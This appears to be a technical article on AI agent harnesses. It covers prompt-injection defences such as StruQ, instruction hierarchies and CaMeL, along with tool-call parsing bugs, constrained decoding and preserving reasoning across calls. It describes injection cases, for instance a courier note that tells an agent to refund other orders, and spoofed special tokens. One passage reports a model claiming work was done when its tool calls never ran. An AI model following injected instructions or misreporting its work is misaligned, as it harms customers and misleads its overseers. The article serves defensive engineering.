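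In a log, this failure looks like excessive caution. The tool call succeeds and the result is well formed, but the next assistant message discusses the result instead of using it. A developer who thinks the model is too cautious may tell Claude to trust tool results, which would remove the protection against real injections. Anthropic's fix is to move the instruction into a user message after the result, or into a later system message, and to keep only data in the tool result. Here the photo rule applies to every refund, so it could go in the system prompt. If the rule applied only to certain orders, the tool could return `"photo_required": true` and the developer could explain that field in the tool's description.

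The wrong label may also weaken instructions the model wrote for itself. Ye and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that coding agents abandon their plans partway because harnesses store the plans as tool output, which models learn to treat as disposable.

According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 can also mistake a correctly labeled system message for untrusted text and ignore it when it comes directly after a tool result. This matters most when a harness passes on something the user typed while the agent was working. Anthropic suggests relaying those words in a system message with other recent models, but with these two, the harness should add them as plain user text after the last tool result.

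That advice is consistent with Anthropic's warning that text after tool results leads Claude to end its turn early. The warning concerns a stock phrase added every time, which sets up a pattern, whereas a customer who writes "actually, I'd rather have a replacement" does so once and needs an answer. Anthropic still puts the harness's notices in a system message after the tool result, even for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so operators who rely on such notices should test that these models act on them.

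### Cleaning the text and training the model

Defences against role confusion differ in how much they leave to the model.

| Defence | What code guarantees | What still depends on training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing special tokens from outside text | Outside text can't create a real message boundary | Whether the model ignores text that merely sounds like another speaker | Small changes to some harmless text |
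| Training on separate channels | Only what the filter above guarantees | Whether the model ignores instructions in data | Training, and sometimes slightly worse replies |
| Marking the source in each token's embedding | Outside text can't change its own mark | Whether the model acts on the mark | Retraining and a modified server |
| Keeping outside text away from the planner | Outside text can't add actions to the plan | Whether the values taken from the text are right | Failed tasks and more tokens |

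Special tokens are the easiest part to protect. If software converts a whole prompt to tokens at once, text in an order note that spells out an end-of-message marker can become a real marker, and the rest of the note then looks like a new message. The serving software can prevent this by converting outside text separately, with special tokens switched off, or by deleting the markers first. If the operator uses a vendor's API, the vendor has to do this. The operator can still encode outside text as a JSON string, as Anthropic recommends, so that a stray quotation mark or tag can't end the field early. Anthropic describes the result as unambiguously data, which is true for a parser, but the model still processes the words, and Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that the style of the text will influence it.

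StruQ, an early system, combined such a filter with training. Its front end took the prompt and the data separately, removed reserved markers from the data and joined the two with special separators. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on examples that included some with extra instructions in the data, where the correct answer ignored them. Afterwards, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, with little or no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Attacks refined by automated search were harder to stop. Two such methods had each succeeded 97% of the time on a Llama model, and StruQ cut one to 9% but the other only to 58%. The filter still worked in those cases, but the training hadn't prepared the model for inputs so unlike its examples.

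The instruction hierarchy extends the same approach from two channels to several. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow it using simple tasks with a rule in a high-ranking message, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model searched for low-ranking messages that would make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. A short program checked only whether each response followed the rule, so the attacking model couldn't succeed by persuading the grader. Some tasks rewarded GPT-5-Mini for answering harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

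Across 16 benchmarks, the model followed the higher-ranking instruction in 94.1% of cases, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attempts as they went, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves about one failure in eight. On conflicts between system and developer messages, it stayed at 86%. Scores on science and mathematics tests hardly changed, but the model won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model on chat tasks, down from 71%, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The gain in following the right instruction is substantial, but the behaviour is learned, and an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day will still sometimes follow the wrong one.

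Four roles also give only a coarse ranking when an agent has dozens of sources. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes marking individual passages with a privilege number, which the harness could assign according to source. The shop could then rank its own stock records above couriers' notes, though both arrive as tool results. Because the numbers are written into the text, the harness would have to strip fake ones from outside content. The model would also have to learn to follow the real ones.

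Source embeddings put the mark where no text can imitate it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists them among the main methods for improving obedience to the hierarchy. A model converts each token into a vector before processing it, and this method adds a second vector for the source:

xₜ = e(yₜ) + s(sourceₜ)

Here e(yₜ) is the usual vector for the token at position t, and s is a vector that the software picks based on the token's source. Every word of a courier's note would carry this mark, however long the note, whereas a tag appears only at the note's edges. But the later layers mix the mark with everything else in the text, so the model still has to learn to use it. Ye and colleagues propose using role probes to check whether a defence like this changes how a model represents roles or merely teaches it more attack patterns. Most operators can't adopt source embeddings, because doing so requires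 retraining the model and changing the server.

Many operators can have a small model screen each tool result for injected instructions before the main model reads it, as Anthropic recommends. Gupta and Tembey's results suggest testing whether the screen misses the attacks that would work on the main model. One detector trained to recognise injections reached an AUROC of 0.90 on Qwen for attacks that failed, but only 0.64 for attacks that worked. Blatant injections may be easy for both the detector and the main model to spot, in which case a screen mostly catches attacks that would have failed anyway. However, that detector used Qwen's hidden states, and a screen that reads the text could behave differently.

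### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A stronger guarantee requires a different design, in which the model that chooses actions never reads outside text at all. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, is the best-known example. One model, the planner, sees the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a short program. A second model, the reader, sees outside text but has no tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and passes values between them. If the shop refunded breakages only when the courier confirmed them, the program might be:

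```
order  = look_up_order(7315)
report = get_courier_report(7315)
broken = ask_reader("Does this report confirm breakage?", report)
if broken:
    refund_order(7315, order.paid)
```

If the courier's report contains an instruction to refund three other orders, the reader may be completely fooled, but the program has no line that refunds other orders, and the planner never sees the report. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally describes this property: no instruction hidden in outside content can make the planner call a tool. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well either model recognises an attack.

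It covers which actions can run, but not whether the information behind them is true. A false report can still make `broken` true and trigger the refund. CaMeL adds source tags to values, which the interpreter sets rather than a model, so that a monitor can block a call whose arguments came from an untrusted source. In the program above, the monitor would allow the refund because the order number and the price both come from trusted sources. The report affects only whether the refund happens. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* argues more generally that tags that follow data but not branches are insufficient for some plans. The shop would need a further rule, such as human approval for any refund that depends on an outside report.

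How much the design lowers an agent's success rate depends on how predictable the task is. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and tested it on the OSWorld benchmark. On 109 tasks that an ordinary agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, the isolated version succeeded on 31 at the first attempt and on 62 when allowed five attempts. The paper's headline figure of 57% of frontier performance is the five-attempt result. The planner had to foresee every pop-up and missing button without seeing the screen, so its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches. On AgentDojo, a benchmark whose tools have fixed inputs and outputs, programs averaged about five calls and four branches. The shop agent's tasks are much more like AgentDojo's.

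The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Fides is a similar system that hides tool outputs from the planner but calls it again before each action. A version based on Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent because it sent the full history with every call. Foerster and colleagues also confirmed that false information on a screen could steer a plan into a harmful branch. Neither of the two kinds of cross-check they tried on the reader's answers reliably stopped this, and stricter settings interfered with legitimate work.

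Some tasks don't fit the design. If a customer asks the agent to follow the returns procedure in a manufacturer's email, the planner can't write the program because the steps are in untrusted text that it can't read. *ATrust* (2026) reports the same difficulty on two agent benchmarks, where defences with a fixed trust boundary often made the agent much less useful because later steps depended on what earlier steps had found. Its method, which expands the boundary as the task proceeds, kept attack success low and preserved more of the agent's ability to finish its work, although some stricter defences let fewer attacks through. For the shop, it may be simpler to let an ordinary agent read the manufacturer's email and draft a reply, with no refund tool available until a person has approved the steps.

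## Formatting tool calls and results

The model writes each tool call as text, and a part of the serving software called the parser has to find that text and turn it into data for the harness. Each model family learns its own way of writing calls, so each needs a matching parser. Here is the kettle lookup in the style of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, again with words in place of the special tokens:

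```
Model writes     «open call» call:look_up_order{order:7315} «close call»
Parser returns   "tool_calls": [{"id": "c1", "function":
                   {"name": "look_up_order",
                    "arguments": "{\"order\": 7315}"}}]
Harness runs     look_up_order(order=7315)
```

Most harnesses look for tool calls only in the `tool_calls` field, because searching ordinary text for them would require knowing every model's syntax and would break streaming (Wilson, 2026, *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*). So if the parser that fills this field misses a call, the tool doesn't run, and a garbled call may run the wrong thing.

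### Calls that never reach the harness

If the server has no parser for the model's format, the call stays in the reply as ordinary text, and the shop's customer would see a line of code. Wilson, writing for the voice-agent company LiveKit, describes an agent that read its call aloud, starting with "call colon finish underscore conversation". A quick test is to send the server one question that needs a tool and check which field of the response holds the call. If it is in the text field, the model has already written the call, so rewriting the prompt or the tool's description won't help.

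The fault is harder to notice when nobody reads the model's raw output. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, ran the small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a standard test of tool calling. It scored 0.00 on simple calls with the setup documented for its wider model family, but the same weights scored 0.96 with a template and parser made for that model. In the failing setup, the server reported success for every request and returned an empty list of calls, although 166 of 200 responses contained a call in usable JSON.

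Replacing only the template or only the parser recovered none of the 200 calls, while replacing both recovered 196. The template shows the model how to write a call, and the parser can read only calls in a particular form, so the two have to match. Neither was faulty by itself, so a developer who checks them separately may find nothing wrong.

This mismatch can also hide differences between models. The server reported no calls from any of five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, but responses with an unparsed call rose from 0 in 100 for the smallest to about 80 in 100 for the largest. On 115 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, the matching setup raised the 7B model's executed calls from 0 to 636. The model still used its tools poorly, and solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance.

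Models that reason before they answer need a second parser to separate the reasoning from the reply. According to Wilson, if either parser is missing, tool calls can disappear while ordinary conversation still works.

### Calls that arrive damaged

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b occasionally wrote a special token in the wrong place, and the server passed on the broken output as a valid call. Some calls arrived with no arguments, and others had the text of a special token attached to the tool's name. The model fixed 42% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, although OpenAI had reported 62%.

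In one case, the model tried to read part of a file, but a stray token had damaged the tool name and the harness rejected it as invalid. The model couldn't see the stray token, so it concluded that it had used the tool wrongly. Its second attempt had a different formatting error and never ran. It then gave up on reading the file and ran a search. From the log, the model would seem careless with tool names and easily distracted.

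Gupta and colleagues changed the server to report these broken outputs as retryable errors. The harness then discarded each broken output and reran the model from the same point, so the broken call never entered the history. After this fix, the score rose to 64.64%.

Streaming can also corrupt tool calls. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes parsers that could produce invalid calls whenever a chunk of streamed output contained more than one token. A test that delivered one token at a time wouldn't reveal the bug.

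A formatting error is most dangerous when the damaged call still looks valid. Suppose `refund_order` treats a missing amount as the full value of the order. If the parser drops the amount from a $5.00 partial refund on a $38.00 order, the shop refunds all $38.00 and the log records a successful call. A tool that moves money should therefore reject a call with a missing amount.

### Rebuilding the history as the model wrote it

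At the next step, the harness sends the call back as part of the history and the template turns it into text again. The new text can differ from what the model wrote:

```
Model wrote     {"order": 7315, "amount": 38.00}
Rebuilt as      {"amount": 38.0, "order": 7315}
```

Two versions of a tool call can mean the same to a program but give the model different tokens. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) lists spacing, argument order and the capitalisation of true and false among the things that can change. Even identical text may produce different tokens when it is tokenised again, because there are often several ways to split a word and the model doesn't always use the standard one.

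The first effect is slower and more expensive processing, because the server can reuse its earlier computation only up to the first token that differs. A drop in reuse can also help developers find faults. Gupta and colleagues discovered the damaged gpt-oss calls after noticing that cache reuse had dropped to zero in the middle of tasks.

Second, the model may copy the altered form. *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, a forum thread, suggests that malformed calls in Gemma's history cause it to write more of them. This is plausible because models copy patterns in their context, but the thread includes no measurements to support the diagnosis. The harm is more certain in reinforcement learning, because the training software adjusts the weights based on tokens the model never chose.

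When the harness controls the server, it can keep the model's original tokens and add only the new tool result. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option that returns those tokens through the ordinary API. With a vendor's API, the nearest equivalent is to send the assistant's message back unchanged. The harness still has to parse the arguments to run the tool, but it should keep the original message for the history.

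The harness should run its own checks on the parsed values. Anthropic warns that Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards may escape slashes and non-English characters differently from older ones. JSON allows `/etc/passwd` to appear as `\/etc\/passwd`, so a filter that searches the raw text for a forbidden path could miss it.

Templates themselves can rewrite the past. Hugging Face tested 19 open-weight templates to see whether adding a tool result changed any of the text before it. Only Qwen3's failed, because it removed an empty reasoning block, and a one-line change fixed it. But a template can pass this test and still put things in the wrong order, as Gemma 4's did. If the model wrote a sentence before a call, the template moved that sentence to after the result:

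```
Model wrote     I'll look up the order first. «call» «result»
Rebuilt as      «call» «result» I'll look up the order first. «close»
```

At the next step, the model would read that it had received the result, then announced a lookup and ended its turn. In a Hugging Face thread, users reported confused reasoning after such histories and agents that stopped after one successful call. In a few small trials, moving the announcement back to its original place seemed to help, as did opening a new turn after it.

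A fix posted to the model's Hugging Face repository balanced the markers that open and close turns. It also made the template raise an error if a call's arguments arrived as a JSON string, as they do in the parser's output above. The old template silently turned these strings into malformed calls, with doubled braces in an example from jscott3201 (2026). The fix's list of changes doesn't mention the misplaced sentence.

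According to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*, Google said an update had fixed tool-calling bugs and reduced cut-off answers. Google also published higher scores for the 31B model. For example, its score rose 10.1 points to 62.7% on a telecoms support test, but only 0.4 points on the benchmark where Wang and Sang found their mismatch. The Decoder doesn't say how much of the update changed the template and how much changed the weights, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the template repair.

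### Returning results to the right call

Anthropic's API rejects a request if any call's identifier has no matching result, or if other text comes before the results. The model therefore never continues past a call without a result. But a harness that crashes during a refund has to supply a result before it can resume, even though it may not know whether the refund went through. It can write "Outcome unknown. Check whether order 7315 has been refunded before trying again," which is accurate and could prevent a second payment.

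Identifiers also have to be in a form that every component accepts. *IntentKV* (2026) describes a server that created long identifiers beginning with "call_", while the checking software for Mistral's models accepted only nine-character identifiers made of letters and digits. The first call worked, but every conversation failed on its second request. The Gemma repair makes a similar fault less obvious, because the new template labels a result "unknown" instead of crashing when its identifier matches no call. The agent keeps running, but the model has to infer what the result refers to.

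Some APIs have a separate field for marking a result as an error, while others leave the harness to include this in the text. The field lets code count failures or stop retries without interpreting a sentence, but the model also needs a sentence explaining the error. If a refund call returns only "Error", the model can't tell whether the call failed before or after the money moved, so it might reasonably try again. With "No refund made: the amount is above the $38.00 paid", the model can see what happened and what to change.

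Gupta and colleagues' harness follows this principle. Every shell command returns its status, exit code, output and error text. When the output is too long, the harness cuts the middle and keeps the end, where test results usually appear. After an edit, it returns the changed lines, so the model doesn't have to check them separately. The harness matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 comparisons, though Gupta and colleagues didn't measure how much of that came from better feedback.

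A model that receives no tool result may assume the call succeeded. In the Gemma thread, one user described calls that appeared as text and never ran, yet the model reported the work as done. When corrected, it apologised and then did the same thing again. A different template fixed this in one coding agent but not in two others, which suggests that those two had faults of their own.

### When the model can't stop calling tools

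Even a well-formed history can cause trouble if every step looks the same. JetBrains' *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction* describes a test of an agent on a real software bug. After about 100 messages, the history was nearly too long for the context window, so the harness asked the model to summarise what it had learned about the project. The model responded with another tool call. The harness saved that call as the summary, so the agent lost everything it had learned and began the task again.

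The engineer sent the request with an empty tool list, and the model called a tool anyway. Moving the request into the system prompt didn't help. In one attempt the model wrote a summary, but as the contents of a file it tried to save.

Removing the pattern worked. The harness joined the whole history into one string, with ordinary tags around each call and result, and sent it as a single user message below a system instruction to summarise it. The model then received one document to summarise instead of 100 messages in which each result led to another call. The engineer had already tried moving the instruction, so the change to the history probably made the difference. This was a single incident with an unnamed model, but it is a clear case of pattern copying overriding an explicit request.

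The agent then had a good summary but still began exploring the project from scratch. The engineer fixed this by adding an assistant message in which the agent said it had compressed its memory partway through the task, followed by a user message that read "Great, please continue." The harness wrote both messages, so it should record itself as their source. Otherwise, a permission check might treat "please continue" as a person's approval.

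An empty tool list removes the tool descriptions, but the model can still write a call. Constrained decoding can prevent this by blocking the token that opens a call.

### What a schema can guarantee

A schema is a formal description of the data a program will accept. Suppose the shop adds a reason to its refund tool:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "order":  {"type": "integer"},
   "amount": {"type": "number"},
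   "reason": {"enum": ["broken", "late", "wrong_item"]}},
 "required": ["order", "amount", "reason"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The last line forbids extra fields. During constrained decoding, the serving software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

p′(y) = p(y) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens), if token y is allowed
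p′(y) = 0, otherwise

When the model reaches the value of `reason`, its probabilities might look like this, if each word is one token:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cracked | 0.60 | 0 |
| broken | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| late | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| wrong_item | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0 |

The model's most probable word isn't one of the three allowed reasons, so it will probably write "broken", which is correct. Unless the output hits the length limit, the finished call will have the right fields, with a whole number for the order and one of the three reasons.

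This works less well when a word takes several tokens. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that the method checks only whether the next token is allowed, not where it leads. A model that wants to write "warped" might begin with "w", which is allowed because "wrong_item" starts the same way. The method then blocks every other continuation, and the call reports that the shop sent the wrong item.

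A schema can also exclude the right answer. A customer who has simply changed their mind fits none of the three reasons, so the list needs an "other" option. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about choosing tools. If the grammar allows only the names of ten tools, the model can't decline to use one unless the developer includes "no tool" as an option.

Within these limits, the benefit can be large. Wang and Sang gave Llama 3.1 8B programming problems and one tool, which tested its code. On 22 of 100 problems, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to write. A strict schema eliminated these calls and raised the number of problems solved from 44 to 61.

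But a call can satisfy the schema and still contain the wrong value, such as order 7351 instead of 7315. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) tested constraints on diffusion language models, which repeatedly refine a whole passage instead of writing it left to right. The constraints corrected calls written as prose, miscapitalised argument names and invented functions, but other calls fitted the schema and still gave the wrong location. Anthropic's strict mode doesn't yet support text patterns, so it can't require an order code to have the right form. The harness has to look up the order and check that it belongs to this customer.

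### Whether strict formats make models less accurate

Several studies have examined whether models reason less well when they have to produce JSON or another fixed format. Their results differ on how much accuracy is lost and whether the loss comes from asking for the format or enforcing it.

| Study | Test | Cost of asking for the format | Further cost of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open-weight models on maths, science and logic | 4.2 points on average | 1.6 points on average |
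| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Three open-weight models on school maths | Small, or a slight gain | 1.2 to 25.3 points |
| Fan | Four commercial models on hard maths | 0.6 to 36.2 points | Not tested |

Lee and colleagues compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, first by asking for the format in the prompt and then by also enforcing it with constrained decoding. The open-weight models averaged 61.5% when they answered freely, 57.3% when asked for a format and 55.7% when the decoder enforced it. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it even when the prompt only asked for the format. Scores for three of the four commercial models barely fell when they were asked for a format, and some did better on logic puzzles.

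*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the cause. On 200 school maths problems, asking for JSON did little harm, but enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues found that the request alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 6.6 points on average, perhaps because their tasks were harder. The effect of enforcement appears to depend heavily on the model. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), which tested how well models write structured records, constraints raised one weak model's score from 0% to 75% but cut that of the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%.

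*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that requiring a format hurts performance when a task already takes most of a model's capacity. Requiring JSON left Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on hard maths at about 89% but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.7% to 52.5%. Haiku scored 80.7% with equally detailed instructions but no required format, so prompt length explains only a small part of the drop.

Lee and colleagues found instead that JSON slightly improved Haiku 4.5's score on competition maths, but they asked for two fields, the reasoning and the answer. Fan's schema also required the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and the output limit cut off 49% of Haiku's answers. Haiku's loss shrank to 4.7 points with four times the limit and disappeared with a simple schema. The two studies mostly agree about Haiku when the schema is short and the model has room to finish.

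GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's theory. It lost 28 points even though none of its answers were cut off, and a higher limit barely helped. The evidence from stronger models is less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, but a difference that size could be chance. Sonnet seemed unaffected, but that is also uncertain. It first scored 93% with the long schema, then 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service.

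Both studies found that models do better when they reason first and format afterwards. When Lee and colleagues moved the formatting to a second request, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. An agent can get much of this benefit in one step by writing a few sentences before a tool call, unless the harness forces it to begin with the call.

None of these tests involved an agent using tools to complete a task, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calls. Unlike a maths answer, which can be right in any format, a tool call fails if a field name is wrong. That helps explain why strictness improved Llama 3.1 8B's results for Wang and Sang but harmed them in *Inference for Reasoning Models*. A refund call also has only three short values, which the model can work out beforehand. The risk is probably greater when the argument itself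 is hard to write, such as a long database query. Since the effect varies so much between models, a developer should run the agent's own tasks with strict mode on and off, and count correct outcomes as well as valid calls.

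## Keeping the model's reasoning across tool calls

Reasoning before a tool call helps the model write the call, but the model can't yet know what will come back. Suppose the kettle lookup returns something unexpected:

```
{"id": "c1", "item": "kettle", "status": "delivered",
 "paid": 38.00, "refunded": 10.00}
```

Someone at the shop has already refunded $10.00, so the agent should now refund at most $28.00. Its chance of getting this right depends on when the model can reason.

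| Arrangement | Before the lookup | After the lookup | What the model can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasoning first | Plans to find the price and refund all of it | Writes the refund call at once | The amount, but against a written plan that is now wrong |
| Reasoning between calls | Makes the same plan | Reasons again, then acts | The amount and the plan, for example by asking about the earlier refund |
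| No reasoning | Writes the lookup call at once | Writes the refund call at once | The amount, if it can subtract without any working |

In every arrangement, the model reads the new field before it writes the amount. But without a second reasoning block, it has to identify the earlier refund and subtract it while writing a single number.

Switching reasoning off can also cause formatting faults that are hard to parse. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 5 without reasoning occasionally writes tool calls as plain text, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a call it needs if the harness also asks for JSON. A harness can switch reasoning off by accident if it changes the setting between a call and its result. The API then disables reasoning for that request, and the only sign is a response with no reasoning block.

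### Fresh reasoning and old notes

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) compared similar arrangements using two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. From time to time, it received a notice that a background job had switched a file's lock, but the notice didn't give the new state. The prompt always contained every earlier command and result, so the agent could work out which files were locked.

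They measured the violation rate V, the share of attempts to move or delete a file that hit a locked one, and separated two effects:

effect of reasoning at each step = V(no reasoning) − V(reasoning, old reasoning deleted)
effect of keeping old reasoning = V(reasoning, old reasoning deleted) − V(reasoning, old reasoning kept)

For Qwen3-8B, the first effect was 20.9 percentage points. The second was 0.5 points, which could be chance. Keeping old reasoning mattered more in episodes twice as long, where it cut the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

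Old reasoning can cause mistakes when conditions change unexpectedly. In 75 cases, an earlier reasoning note correctly said that a file was unlocked, and then the background job locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the note was in its history and in 10 when it wasn't. With both the note and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases. The model may have made fewer mistakes with neither only because it moved fewer files overall. In a related test, Qwen3-8B moved 18 of the 114 files it should have moved when it didn't reason, compared with 45 when it did.

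When Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each announcement with its position, such as "Event after command 4", unsafe moves by the agent that reasoned fell from 26 to 13 out of 75 in a repeat of the test. A harness could number its notices in the same way.

Giving the model the current facts helped less than letting it reason. On one set of saved prompts, Qwen3-8B without reasoning had a violation rate of 49%. An accurate table of every file's lock and location, placed just before the command, lowered the rate to 32%, while the model's own reasoning lowered it to 6%. The model often moved files that the table listed as locked. A harness that replaces reasoning with a summary of the facts may therefore lose much of the benefit.

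### What a dropped block takes with it

Suppose the model does reason after the lookup, and the payment system then rejects its call:

```
reasoning   $10.00 has already gone back, so refund $28.00. Not
            $38.00, even though that is the price. Then tell the
            customer about both payments.
call c2     refund_order, order 7315, amount 28.00
result c2   error: payment system busy, nothing refunded
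```

If the harness deletes the reasoning before the next step, the model's input still includes a $28.00 refund on a $38.00 order, followed by an error. It no longer includes the reason for the amount, the option the model rejected or the plan to explain both payments. The model can recalculate the amount from the lookup result, but it might instead change it to $38.00 to match the order. The log would then show a retry with a larger sum and no explanation.

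Claude Code lost reasoning like this for about two weeks in 2026, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes. On March 26, Anthropic changed the harness to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made it delete all but the latest block of reasoning on every later request. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the harness deleted even the reasoning from the current turn. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also stopped the server from reusing earlier computation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

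Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. Until April 7, Claude Code also reasoned less by default than before, so the complaints don't measure the effect of lost reasoning alone. A harness could catch such bugs by counting the reasoning blocks in each request and raising an alarm when the number falls unexpectedly.

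### How much dropping reasoning costs

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison, in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*. They ran eight open-weight models three times each on 200 or 794 tool-calling tasks from the BFCL benchmark, with two to eight user turns per task. In one condition, the harness kept all the reasoning. In another, it deleted reasoning from finished turns but kept the current turn's reasoning and all tool calls and results.

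| Model | Tasks solved, reasoning kept | Tasks solved, earlier turns' reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The models also failed in different ways. On one task, Baichuan-M2-32B reached the right result in four calls when the harness kept its reasoning, but made one call and then produced no more output when the harness deleted it. R1-Distill-14B tended to loop, especially when the harness deleted reasoning from only the first 40% of turns. The share of sessions with a repeated identical call then rose from 16.8% to 66.4%, and in one session the model listed the same directory 418 times. Its score still improved slightly, so a developer who looked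 only at scores would miss the loops.

The Qwen3 results may understate how much removing earlier reasoning hurts performance. Mouseli and Moayedi note that Qwen3's chat template removes this reasoning by default, and Li and colleagues built every request with the model's official template. If they left that default on, the Qwen3 models received almost the same history in both conditions. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), which also tested Qwen3 models on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, found that keeping the reasoning improved results by about 3–5% for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

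Keeping the reasoning also helped in other tests. *DeepTool* (2026) trained a model to reason between tool calls and compared keeping that reasoning with passing on only the tool outputs. The version that kept it did better on all seven benchmarks, including a gain of 3.2% on a maths test. MiniMax (2025) reported in a post that its M2 model scored 87 with its earlier reasoning and 64 without it on Tau², a customer-service test. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where M2 scored 69.4 and 67.2. MiniMax wrote the post because many developers were dropping M2's reasoning, often through a widely used OpenAI interface with no way to send it back. The post gives no details of how MiniMax ran the tests.

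Keeping earlier reasoning may have a different effect in ordinary conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash on pursuing goals by talking to a simulated person. Keeping the model's reasoning from earlier messages lowered its average score on three of four tasks, including persuading someone to donate, and raised it on the fourth. Pattern copying doesn't seem to explain the lower scores, because the model reused fewer of its earlier phrases when it could see its old reasoning.

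Training probably explains much of this variation. If a model always saw its earlier reasoning during training, a history with that reasoning removed by the harness is unfamiliar, but none of these studies tested this explanation directly. A developer who wants to save space by deleting reasoning from finished turns can first run 200 tasks with it and 200 without, as Li and colleagues suggest. The margin of error is nearly 10 points, so the test would detect a collapse like Baichuan's but not a loss of 3 points. The case for keeping reasoning within a turn is stronger, and some vendors now require it.

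### How vendors check that reasoning comes back

The harness stores the conversation, so it can lose or change the reasoning between requests. Vendors deal with this by giving the harness a sealed copy of the reasoning and checking that copy when the harness sends it back.

Anthropic calls a reasoning block a thinking block. Its signature field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the server decrypts when the harness sends the block back. Any readable text in the block is a summary written by another model, and on recent models the block has no readable text by default. A harness that deletes blocks that look empty therefore deletes the reasoning. If the harness alters a thinking block in the latest assistant message before returning a tool result, the API rejects the request with an error stating that thinking blocks ["cannot be modified"](Anthropic).

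A newer check also covers everything before the block. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a block becomes invalid if the harness changes the system prompt, the list of tools or any earlier message. Even adding a reminder to an old message and removing it on the next request can trigger an error. The harness can still shorten the history with Anthropic's own tools or delete thinking blocks, starting with the oldest. It can also ask the API to drop invalid blocks instead of returning an error, but Claude then continues without that reasoning.

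The help-centre version of Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the check is meant to hinder distillation, which is training another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning by editing the text before a block. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

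Google attaches an encrypted thought signature to the model's tool calls. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the signature to a "save state" that lets the model resume its reasoning when the tool result arrives. In an example from Google's *Thought signatures*, a user asks the agent to check a flight and book a taxi if it is delayed. After the taxi booking, the harness has to return the signatures from both calls. With Gemini 3 models, the request fails if the first call in any step of the current turn has no signature. Google doesn't check earlier turns.

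OpenAI encrypts its reasoning items too, and recommends carrying them forward, according to Li and colleagues' comparison of vendors' policies. DeepSeek returns reasoning as plain text and advises developers to discard it between turns.

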